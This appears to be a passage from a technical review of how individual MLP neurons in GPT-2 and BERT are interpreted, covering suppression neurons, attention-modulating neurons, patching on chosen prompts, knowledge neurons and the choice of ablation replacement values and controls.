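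But the same experiment also showed signs of suppression. In the last two layers, some of the ten neurons gave the leading token strongly negative scores. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups that made up 1.7% of the model's neurons. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revised the conclusion to say that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing tokens. The two sets of results are compatible because Geva and colleagues weighted neurons by how active they were and mostly averaged over the whole model, while Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons by their weights and found the change concentrated at the end of the model.

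Suppression neurons in general, like the neurons that fire before years and make years less likely, are active far more often when the next token is one they suppress. Researchers call a neuron congruent with a token if it instead fires before the token and promotes it. Suppressing the token that comes next can still improve predictions on average if the earlier layers overestimate its probability. Suppose that in some contexts the earlier layers give years a 60% probability, but a year follows only 40% of the time. A suppression neuron that lowers this probability to 40% raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.92 nats when a year follows. It lowers the loss by the same amount in the other 60% of cases, so the average loss falls from 0.75 to 0.67 nats.

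Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression neurons fire when a token from their set is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons, each with its own errors, into a better estimate. Their evidence is that several neurons of both types often affect the same set of tokens. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat any that used just one, and the best single neurons were suppression neurons. This fits the proposal, but it only establishes that the neurons carry complementary information. Testing whether the model combines them in this way would require removing them and checking whether its probabilities become less accurate.

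### Neurons that turn attention heads down

Some neurons in earlier layers act on other parts of the model rather than directly on the output. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, computes a vector from each, and outputs the weighted average of these vectors. The weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot give every position zero weight. Heads often put nearly all their weight on the first token, a marker that opens the text. In the typical head of GPT2-medium-a, the vector for this marker is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the marker outputs almost nothing.

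A neuron could exploit this to control a head. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the marker and 10% elsewhere, and something reduces the marker's share to 60%, the other positions get 40% and the head's output becomes roughly four times as large. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues used the way a head sets its weights. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and gives more weight where the two have a larger dot product. The score for a neuron and a head is

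$$h = w_{out}^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}\,k_{\text{first}}$$

where $w_{out}$ is the neuron's output weights scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the matrix that produces the head's queries, and $k_{\text{first}}$ is the marker's key. A positive score means that the neuron's output makes the query match the marker better, so activating the neuron should turn the head down.

They tested this prediction from weights with an intervention. Neuron 4.3594 of GPT2-medium-a has the highest score in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5. They used a path ablation, which removed the neuron's contribution from the input to that one head, at the current position, and left it in place for the rest of the model. When the neuron's activation had been positive, the ablation reduced the head's attention to the marker and increased the size of its output, as the score predicted. They give five more examples, all in later layers of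 the same model. The experiment measured the head's output and not the model's final prediction, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on these neurons.

### Comparing input and output weights

Input weights are harder to interpret than output weights, because the residual stream in the middle of the model mixes tokens, positions and the results of earlier layers. A simple first step is to compare the two sets of weights. A neuron adds more of whatever it detects if its input and output weights point in the same direction, and removes some of it if they point in opposite directions.

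Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 newer models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). Neurons that strengthen what they detect dominated the early and middle layers, while neurons in later layers tended to remove what they detect. Neurons in those models have two input vectors instead of one, so the finding may not apply to GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the most frequently active neurons in GPT2-small-a have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. They could not explain these neurons, most of which are in the first quarter of the model.

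### Finding context-sensitive neurons in the first layer

Input weights are easiest to interpret in the first layer, where the MLP receives only the token and position vectors and the output of one set of attention heads. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this simplicity to find neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to properties of the surrounding text, such as its topic or variety of English.

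A head's attention weight on an earlier token depends on how far back the token is and what it is. Gibson approximates the weight as a position factor times a content factor, divided by the sum of these products over all positions so that the weights add up to 1. LayerNorm makes this split inexact, but the approximation typically misplaces only about 5% of the attention. The sum is awkward because it depends on every token in the text. In six of the first layer's 12 heads, however, attention falls off slowly with distance and depends only weakly on content, so the sum behaves like an average over hundreds of tokens and changes little from one text to another.

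Gibson therefore measured the sums on one ordinary "calibration text" and treated them as constants. What the six heads contribute to a neuron's input then becomes a weighted sum over the text:

$$\text{contribution to neuron } j \;\approx\; \sum_i \text{pos}_i\; c_j(x_i)$$

Here $\text{pos}_i$ depends only on position, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Gibson computed these numbers with "the" as the current token in the middle of a 1,024-token window, and kept the neurons whose 20th-largest absolute value was above 5. Hundreds of neurons qualified.

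Neuron 0.704 is a clear example. Its largest positive values belong to tokens such as "UK", "favour", "colour" and "programme", and its largest negative ones to "favor", "color", "Texas" and "GOP". It responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so it could not have been found from activations there. Other neurons respond to astronomy (0.508) and computer code (0.1498).

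Gibson checked the approximation by running the model on 1,000 web texts, substituting "the" at each position in turn, and measuring the six heads' actual contribution. The median correlation between the predicted and actual contributions was 0.95, and the approximation left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of very common words. For neuron 0.1710, which responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution on passages from the Bible.

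The method avoids the narrow text collections that produced the illusion in BERT, and each experiment took less than a minute on one modest graphics processor. But it leaves out the current token, the other six heads and the neuron's bias, which also affect whether the neuron fires. The published list also probably makes the neurons look tidier than they are. A language model, DeepSeek R1, labelled them from their top 50 tokens and was told to drop any neuron whose tokens were mostly odd fragments. Gibson also left out several neurons that seemed to encode social stereotypes.

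### Tracing a neuron's inputs in later layers

By layer 11, a neuron's input includes contributions from 33,792 earlier neurons. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, devised a way to rank them. Before GELU, a neuron's value is a sum over everything that earlier parts of the model wrote to the residual stream:

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w_{in}\cdot u_s) + b$$

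Each component $s$ is an earlier neuron, one of the 768 dimensions of an attention layer's output, a token or position vector, or a constant. Its activation is $c_s$ and the vector it writes is $u_s$. $Z$ is the LayerNorm denominator and $b$ the neuron's bias. Knittel and Pfister score an earlier neuron or attention dimension by how much its term in the sum varies across text:

$$R_s = (w_{in}\cdot u_s)^2\;\mathrm{Var}(c_s/Z)$$

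The first factor comes from the weights and the second from running the model on sample text. A component with a dot product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1.0. One with a dot product of 2 but a standard deviation of 0.1 scores only 0.04 because it is almost constant, even though it is well aligned with the neuron.

They then tested the ranking with a form of patching. For each neuron, they kept the token and position vectors and the real activations of the top-ranked components, replaced the activations of all other components with their averages, and compared the neuron's resulting activation with its true one. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5. When they kept 5% of components, most layers scored above 0.9 on a measure of how well the patched values separate active from inactive neurons, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

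Knittel and Pfister call these dependencies sparse, but a neuron in layer 11 has about 43,000 upstream neurons and attention dimensions, and 5% of those is still more than 2,000. Fewer matter on any given token, because most neurons are inactive. When Knittel and Pfister also averaged out all but the most active 5% of upstream activations, the results barely changed.

In a harder test, they applied the restriction to every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could build up through the model. Perplexity stayed close to normal when the restriction was moderate. In GPT-2 Small, their ranking clearly beat keeping the most variable components until the share kept fell to somewhere between 10% and 5%. Choosing components at random did noticeable damage even with 75% kept. Ranking by dot products alone worked nearly as well as the full score in GPT-2 Small, so the weights contain most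 of the information about which components drive a neuron. In GPT-2 Medium, adding the activation statistics made a visible difference.

Knittel and Pfister found that keeping just 1% of the upstream components was nearly enough in the first layer. They infer that the current token and its position largely determine those neurons' values, with little influence from attention. This seems to conflict with Gibson's result, but their figure is an average over all 3,072 neurons in the layer, while Gibson selected the ones most sensitive to attention. Gibson also fixed the current token as "the", which removes the largest source of variation and leaves mainly the surrounding text to vary.

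The patching check shows that the kept components are enough to reproduce a neuron's value, though Knittel and Pfister note that a smaller set might also be enough. They did not test whether any particular component is necessary, and some may be redundant.

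## Interventions on chosen prompts: patching and attribution down to one neuron

Changing a neuron's activation on a chosen prompt gives direct evidence of cause and effect, which examining activations and weights alone does not. But the result is specific to that prompt, so the findings depend heavily on which prompts the researchers choose.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

Whether to write "a" or "an" depends on the next word, but GPT-2 has to produce the article first. In 2023, two researchers at a 48-hour hackathon tried to find out how it predicts the right one. They started with GPT-2 Small but could not find a prompt where its top prediction was " an" (the space is part of the token), so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 neurons. Their result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 Small has a similar neuron.

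The prompt that finally worked begins with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree and ends with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, it ranked continuations such as "picked up" higher. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made " a" the top prediction.

They then ran the lemon prompt again, each time copying in one set of activations from the apple run. If $d$ is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", the share of the difference that a patch recovers is

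$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

For example, if $d$ is 2 on the apple prompt and −1 on the lemon prompt, a patch that raises $d$ on the lemon run to 0.5 has a recovery of 50%. Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves $d$ unchanged and negative if it pushes the model further towards " a".

When whole MLP layers were patched, layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for GPT-2's predictions in general, so the researchers concentrated on layer 31, which recovered 49% of the difference. They then patched its neurons one at a time, and neuron 31.892 recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer. Together, the other 5,119 neurons contributed nothing on this pair of prompts, though some may have helped and others hurt.

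A neuron with high recovery could raise the logit of " an", lower that of " a", or write something that a later layer uses. To find out which this neuron does, the researchers computed what they call congruence, the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's embedding. In GPT-2, this equals the token's score in logit attribution. The neuron's congruence with " an" was far higher than with ordinary tokens, and the other outliers were variants such as "An" and " An", so the neuron promotes " an" directly.

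Across about 10 million tokens from the Pile, " an" was the model's top prediction more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at the highest activations. The relationship was noisy, possibly because other neurons also promote " an". The model made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times, which helps explain why a good prompt was so hard to find.

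The relationship was weaker for other neurons. Neuron 28.1921 is highly congruent with " though", but its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model would predict that word. The neuron also promotes " however", and the test counted it as a failure when the model predicted " however" instead. The researchers then searched for pairs of a neuron and a token in which neither had a close rival. In the five best pairs, activation and prediction were strongly related. This suggests that congruence is most useful when a neuron promotes one token and few other neurons promote the same one.

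These results explain what neuron 31.892 does once it is active. They leave open the original question of how GPT-2 predicts that a word starting with a vowel is coming.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, carried out a similar search in GPT-2 Small itself. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a number above 32. They generated 10,000 of these, with 120 different nouns in place of "war", and left out years that GPT-2 represents as one token. Their main measure was the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones:

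$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit number $y$. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7%.

For their patches, Hanna and colleagues took activations from the same prompts with the start year changed to end in 01. Almost every year in the 1700s comes after 1701, so a patched component no longer helps rule out years that are too early. They used path patching, which changes what a component sends to one destination, such as the final logits, and leaves its other outputs alone. MLP layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with a few attention heads that bring them the start year. When only these parts had access to the real start year, the probability difference was still 72.7%, about 89% of its normal value.

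That figure is for whole MLP layers. To study individual neurons, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10, which mostly affects the logits directly. Patching most of them had almost no effect on performance. They then checked which years the most important neurons promoted for each start year, and found that no neuron computed greater-than by itself.

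In fact no single neuron could. Because a neuron's scores are fixed, a different start year can make the pattern stronger or weaker but cannot move the point where it switches from lowering years to raising them. Several neurons together can. Suppose there are only four possible end years and three neurons:

- Neuron A always has an activation of 1, lowers 20 and 40 by 1, and raises 60 and 80 by 1.
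- Neuron B has an activation of 2 when the start year is 30 and is otherwise inactive. Its score is +1 for 40 and 0 for the rest.
- Neuron C has an activation of 2 when the start year is 70 and is otherwise inactive. Its score is −1 for 60 and 0 for the rest.

| Start year | Active neurons | Total for 20 | Total for 40 | Total for 60 | Total for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A, B | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
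| 50 | A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 70 | A, C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The totals are positive exactly when the end year is later than the start year, though neuron A alone would give the wrong sign in two of the three rows. The real neurons have less tidy patterns but show some of the same variety. The fourth most important neuron promotes later years for every start year. The third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years.

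The contributions of the top ten neurons add up to a rough version of greater-than, and those of the top 100 or 200 to a sharper one. Hanna and colleagues show this in heat maps but don't report what percentage of the behaviour the top ten recover. To check whether LayerNorm was distorting these results, they patched the ten neurons as a group, recorded the change in the logits, and found the same pattern at a different scale.

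Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, returned to layer 10 to test how few units could recover most of the model's performance. They compared the layer's neurons with the units of a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. On 100 prompts about wars in the 1700s, they kept the units whose activations varied most and set the rest to zero. A handful of transcoder units were enough, but matching them took many more neurons. Ranking units by variation may be unfair to neurons, because a neuron that varies a lot doesn't necessarily matter. The ranking was certainly unreliable for the transcoder, whose 24th-ranked unit made performance sharply worse. The gap between transcoder units and neurons may also be smaller in newer models, where *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026)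 describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

So most layer 10 neurons don't matter for greater-than, but there is no "greater-than neuron" comparable to the " an" neuron. This is unsurprising, because one fixed list of scores is enough to promote one word, while greater-than requires a different list for each start year.

### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

Patching neurons one at a time takes a separate run for each. Using gradients takes less compute, because a single backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with every neuron's activation. But this rate can be misleading when the model is already confident. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer are −2.2 when a neuron's activation is 0, and rise by 2 for each unit of activation. Raising the activation from 0 to 4 increases the probability of the answer from 10% to 99.7%, or about 90 percentage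 points. But the probability curve is almost flat at 4, with a slope of 0.006, so multiplying the slope by the activation attributes only 2 points to the neuron.

Integrated gradients fix this by adding up the slopes all the way from zero to the real activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, define a neuron's score as

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{n}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{n})}{\partial n}\,d\alpha$$

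where $\bar{n}$ is the neuron's real activation and $P(n)$ is the probability of the correct answer when its activation is $n$. They approximate the integral with 20 steps. If only this neuron changes, the exact integral equals $P(\bar{n}) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability that zero ablation would cause. If a researcher scales all the neurons in a layer together, one set of gradients serves for all of them. The scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the layer, but an individual score may no longer match the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

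Dai and colleagues used the method to look for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, which has the same number of MLP neurons as GPT-2 Small but fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For each fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they wrote several prompts with the answer missing. On each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected on most of the prompts, to exclude those that responded to the wording.

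This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cutoff for each kind of fact until the average fell between two and five. The effects of changing these neurons are better evidence than their number. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of control neurons, picked by activation alone, reduced that probability by only 1.5%. Two facts of different kinds shared almost no knowledge neurons.

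In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that the method finds influential neurons but dispute that they store knowledge. They applied it to grammar and got similar results. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely before a noun. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons track which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule or a fact.

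They also pointed out that the changes are usually too small to alter the model's answer. A 29% reduction would lower a probability of 60% to 43%, which is often still the highest. In their grammar tests, zeroing the neurons changed BERT's preferred form in at most 5.2% of cases. They also cited other researchers who tried to edit facts this way in two larger models and succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

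This seems a fair criticism of the name and of the hope that editing a few neurons would rewrite a fact. It doesn't change the measured effects on probability, which are still much larger than those of the control neurons. Researchers have also kept using the technique. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a variant to locate knowledge neurons, though its title presents features as better units of analysis than neurons.

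Niu and colleagues also ran their grammar search on GPT-2 Small. It returned neurons 8.1891 and 10.1690 for singular pronouns such as "himself", and 10.3060 and 11.598 for plural ones such as "themselves". It also returned 8.1891 for feminine pronouns such as "herself", so that neuron isn't specific to number. For the choice between a singular and a plural noun, the search returned 14 neurons for singular nouns and 16 for plural ones, many of them in the first layer. The pair of number neurons in BERT therefore has no obvious counterpart in GPT-2 Small. Niu and colleagues made their detailed measurements in BERT, as did Dai and colleagues, but Balogh has since tested the knowledge-neuron idea in GPT-2 Small.

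### Removing groups of neurons chosen for a task

Another approach is to choose a group of neurons by their activations, remove them all, and measure performance on a task. This requires a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, because removing enough neurons of any kind will lower performance somewhat.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied how GPT-2 represents "who did what to whom". They gave the model a sentence and a question about it, such as who took a walk, and trained a small output layer to mark the answer in the sentence, keeping GPT-2's own layers fixed. They looked for neurons whose activations separated roles such as the agent (who performs the action) and the time, and set those neurons to zero. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

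| Model | Neurons removed | Change in score for that role | Change with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1% | +0.1 ± 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Small | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7% | 0.0 ± 0.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6% | +0.4 ± 0.6% |

The agent neurons in GPT-2 Small clearly matter more for this task than random ones. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread information about agents over more neurons. They report a similar decline in the Pythia models, from −8.3% at 70 million parameters to −1.5% at 160 million and +0.5% at 410 million.

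Size can't be the whole explanation, however. Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, but the effect there is about a sixth as large. The time neurons also show the opposite pattern, with a clear effect in GPT-2 Medium and almost none in GPT-2 Small. The selection procedure may have found better neurons in some models. The score also depends on the output layer that Griffiths and Musolesi added, so it measures how much that layer relies on the neurons. GPT-2 may or may not use them the same way when it predicts ordinary text.

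Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small on its normal task of predicting the next token. They had a language model rate how story-like thousands of short passages were, and found 2,534 neurons in GPT-2 Small, 6.9% of the total, whose average activation rose with the rating. They then removed all of these neurons at once and measured the loss on 394 other passages, which people had rated. The loss increased more on passages that were more story-like (correlation 0.84). When they removed random sets of the same size, the correlation was −0.04.

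The separate passages for selection and testing make this result more convincing, and so does the random control. But a correlation doesn't show how large the increases were. It also can't show that the neurons respond to stories as such, because stories differ from other text in simpler ways, such as having more names and past-tense verbs. The set contains more than 2,500 neurons, so the result reveals little about any one of them.

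*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which lacks a random control, shows most clearly why one is needed. The study compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 differed significantly between the two texts. Enkhbayar then removed 50 of the neurons that differed most and had the model continue three prompts from the story. A style score based on short words, sentence length and commas rose from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concluded that neurons that respond to literary prose can hinder writing it.

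That may be true, but the experiment gives little support for it. The test picked out 83% of the neurons, so it hardly isolates specialists in literary style, and removing 50 random neurons might have raised the score just as much. Removing one neuron, or five, lowered the score, which suggests a lot of noise. In a separate experiment, Enkhbayar amplified neurons that preferred Melville, and the output again had more short words, longer sentences and more commas. If removing and amplifying such neurons both push the score in the same direction, any disturbance of the model may do the same. The paper is also inconsistent about its basic measurements, giving the largest standardized difference between the texts as 1.4 in the abstract and 3.12 in the tables.

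### How far a result on chosen prompts carries

A good patching experiment shows how much changing a neuron changes the output on the prompts tested. But patching only detects differences between the two prompts. In the " an" experiment, the model also had to predict an article rather than some other kind of word. Neurons that do this would be about equally active on the apple and lemon prompts, so patching them would have little or no effect, however important they are.

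Other text may also involve different neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that an earlier unit for Polish surnames drives it, but on another prompt the cause could be a unit for English surnames. A single experiment can't rule this out, nor can it rule out that the Polish unit is active on many prompts where the later one stays off.

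Hanna and colleagues tested how well their greater-than result carried over to new kinds of prompt, though for whole layers and attention heads rather than neurons. They disabled everything in GPT-2 Small outside the parts they had identified. The model kept 98.8% of its performance on prompts where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, 88.9% on price ranges, and 67.8% on lists of rising numbers. Leaving another MLP layer and two more heads active raised the last figure to 90.3%.

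The same parts of the model produce the wrong answer on some other prompts. If a prompt gives the year a war ended and asks for the year it started, the answer should be an earlier year, but GPT-2 Small still predicts a later one. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where greater-than would give the right answer, GPT-2 Small repeats the number and uses different parts of the model. "Greater-than" therefore describes well what these parts do on the original prompts, but it doesn't reliably predict when the model will use them.

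Even a neuron with a consistent function may barely affect the average loss, because the contexts where it matters are rare. The token " an" made up about 0.12% of the Pile sample. If removing neuron 31.892 raised the loss by 0.5 nats whenever " an" came next and had no effect elsewhere, the average loss would rise by 0.0006 nats and perplexity by about 0.06%. A test on ordinary text could easily miss an effect that small, even though the same neuron accounts for half the logit difference between the apple and lemon prompts.

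## Ablation on ordinary text: replacement values, metrics and controls

Patching shows what a neuron does on prompts that someone chose in order to reveal it. To find out how much the model relies on a neuron in general, researchers ablate it on ordinary text, such as web pages that nobody selected with the neuron in mind. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Choose the neurons, using text that will not be part of the test.
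2. Choose a value to replace each neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on held-out text twice, once normally and once with the replacement in place at every token.
4. Average the change in loss, or the KL divergence, over all the tokens.
5. Do the same with random sets of neurons that resemble the chosen set, and compare.

Both runs use the same tokens, so it doesn't matter much that some passages are harder to predict than others. The remaining noise comes from differences between tokens in how much the loss changes. If the change has a standard deviation of $s$ across tokens, its average over $T$ tokens has a standard error of about $s/\sqrt{T}$. With $s = 0.1$ nats and 8,192 tokens, the standard error is about 0.001 nats. This is enough to detect an effect of 0.01 nats but not one of 0.001, which would need about 40,000 tokens to reach twice its standard error. Neighbouring tokens are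 not independent, so the real requirement is higher.

### Four replacement values

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. This is a more natural choice for an MLP neuron than for most parts of a model, because GELU outputs roughly 0 when a neuron is inactive. But 0 is an unusual value for the neurons that are active on most tokens.

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. The neuron then contributes the same vector at every token, so it carries no information about the text.

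Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen token or text. The value is one the neuron really produces, but it usually doesn't fit the context. For example, if a neuron for legal text is given its activation from a court ruling while the model processes a recipe, the ablation removes the right information and adds wrong information.

Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

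$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(x, c)\right]$$

Here $L(x,c)$ is the loss on text $x$ when the neuron's activation is fixed at $c$. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss than $c^*$ on the same text. Resampling can't either if the draws are independent of the text, because its expected loss is an average over values of $c$, and an average can't be below the minimum. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest estimate of a neuron's importance. But finding $c^*$ requires a search, whereas computing the mean takes one pass over the data.

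### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose, for simplicity, that replacing an activation $n$ with $c$ raises the loss by $k(n-c)^2$. If the neuron's activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average increase for a constant $c$ is

$$k\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2\right]$$

Mean ablation then raises the loss by $k\sigma^2$ on average, and zero ablation raises it by $k(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$. Resampling raises it by $2k\sigma^2$, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. The mean is the optimal constant in this simple case, but in a real model the optimal constant can differ from the mean.

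Suppose two neurons both have $k = 0.01$. Neuron A's activation is about 3 on every token, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Neuron B's activation is 5 on 4% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Loss increase, zero ablation | 0.0904 | 0.0100 |
| Loss increase, mean ablation | 0.0004 | 0.0096 |
| Loss increase, resample ablation | 0.0008 | 0.0192 |

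Neuron A looks nine times as important as B under zero ablation, but B looks 24 times as important as A under mean ablation. Mean ablation better measures how much information a neuron passes to the rest of the model. Neuron A adds almost the same vector at every token, and the model could have stored that vector in the layer's constant $b_{out}$ instead. Zeroing A damages the model because it removes a constant that later layers have adapted to.

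Wang (2026) prefers mean ablation for this reason, calling it the conservative choice in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang computes the average on the same kind of text as the test. This matters because a neuron's average on source code, for example, may be far from its average on novels.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can give it a value that it never takes and that later layers may handle badly. For example, if the activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 6 on the other half, the mean is 3. A 2024 proposal is to use the neuron's most common value, the peak of its distribution, instead. The researchers tested this on units inside attention heads, where resampling usually did the most damage. Those units don't pass through GELU and their activations are distributed differently, so the results don't show which value is best for MLP neurons.

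### Loss, KL divergence and matched controls

Loss and KL divergence are more closely related than they look. KL divergence can be written as

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\left[-\ln Q(v) + \ln P(v)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the rise in loss if the next token is $v$. KL divergence is therefore the average rise in loss on text the unablated model would write. On human text the rise can be larger or smaller, and it is negative if the ablation corrects a mistake. Other metrics, such as the average probability of the correct token, can rank neurons differently.

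Whichever measure researchers use, the control sets should have as many neurons as the chosen set and the same number in each layer, since a disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the model. Ideally they should also disturb the residual stream by about as much. For one neuron, the average squared length of the disturbance is

$$\|w_{out}\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[(n-c)^2\right]$$

so a neuron with output weights twice as long causes four times the disturbance at the same activations. Few studies match on this. A set of neurons can then look special merely because its neurons are very active or write long vectors.

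Wang uses five control sets, so a chosen set no different from the controls would still rank first by chance one time in six. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from the size of the gap between the chosen set and the controls.

### Ablating the universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the five Stanford copies of GPT-2 Small, using the universal neurons they had found by matching activations across the copies. They used snapshots taken after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training).

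Most of the growth in the share of universal neurons had happened by the first snapshot, a quarter of the way through training. At the main threshold, an excess correlation of 0.5, the share was 4.74% at the first snapshot, 5.56% at the second and 5.71% at the third. Between the first two snapshots, it rose from 9.58% to 10.99% at a threshold of 0.4 and from 2.00% to 2.35% at 0.6, with little growth afterwards in either case. Nandan and colleagues say that universal neurons emerge early, and most of them do exist by the first snapshot. But that snapshot comes after 100,000 steps, and the Stanford group's earlier snapshots could narrow down the timing considerably.

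The share of universal neurons that stayed universal from one snapshot to the next was lowest in roughly layers 2 to 5 and higher in the layers before and after.

They then zeroed all the universal neurons at once and measured the KL divergence and the rise in loss. Both were much larger than when they ablated non-universal neurons. This held at all three snapshots and when they moved the universality threshold to 0.4 or 0.6.

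Zero and mean ablation should give similar results for the typical universal neuron, which is nearly inactive on most tokens, like neuron B in the example. Non-universal neurons more often have average activations further from zero, so zeroing them should, if anything, exaggerate their importance. Ablating the universal neurons still did more damage. Some universal neurons are exceptions, such as those that track position, which can be active over long stretches of text.

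The control is harder to accept as described. According to the paper, ablating "all non-universal neurons" changed the predictions very little. At 300,000 steps, about 2,100 neurons were universal at the 0.5 threshold and about 34,800 were not, so zeroing all the non-universal ones would remove 94% of the model's neurons. If that barely changed the predictions, GPT-2 Small would need only one neuron in 17, a far more surprising result than the one the paper emphasises.

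Other experiments make this very unlikely. Knittel and Pfister saw noticeable damage when they let each neuron receive input from a random 75% of the earlier components and replaced the rest with averages. Wang found that mean-ablating 1,000 random neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small raised the loss by about 0.05 nats. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of neurons, ablating 34,800 would raise the loss by about 1.7 nats and make perplexity more than five times as high. This is a crude extrapolation from different weights and a gentler kind of ablation, but the estimated increase is far larger than a "minimal change".

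The control was most likely a sample of the non-universal neurons, perhaps equal in number to the universal ones. The paper's methods section mentions "control (non-universal) neurons" but doesn't say how many there were or link to code that would show it. If the two groups were the same size, the experiment supports a narrower, plausible conclusion, that universal neurons matter more on average than the same number of other neurons. If the control group was smaller, even that conclusion is in doubt.

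### The first layer as an extended embedding

Nandan and colleagues also ablated the universal neurons one layer at a time. Ablating those in the first layer raised KL divergence and loss far more than ablating those in any deeper layer. From this they infer that the first layer's universal neurons encode critical low-level information.

Part of the gap may come from how many neurons are ablated in each layer. Neurons for single words are the most common universal type and are concentrated in the first two layers, so ablating "all universal neurons in a layer" probably removes more neurons there than in most other layers. It would be fairer to compare the effect per neuron, or to ablate the same number in each layer. Ablating neurons in the first layer also damages the input to all 11 later layers.

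There is another explanation that many interpretability researchers find natural, which is that the first MLP layer finishes a job that the token vectors start. A forum exchange in the comments of Arora, for instance, refers to the layer as "basically part of the embed", meaning the embedding, the table of learned token vectors. On this view, what the rest of the model uses as the vector for a token is closer to

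$$e'(t) \approx e(t) + \mathrm{MLP}_0(e(t))$$

where $e(t)$ is the learned vector for token $t$. (The formula leaves out position, attention and LayerNorm.) If the layer's output depends almost entirely on the token, someone could compute it once for each of the 50,257 tokens and store the results in a table.

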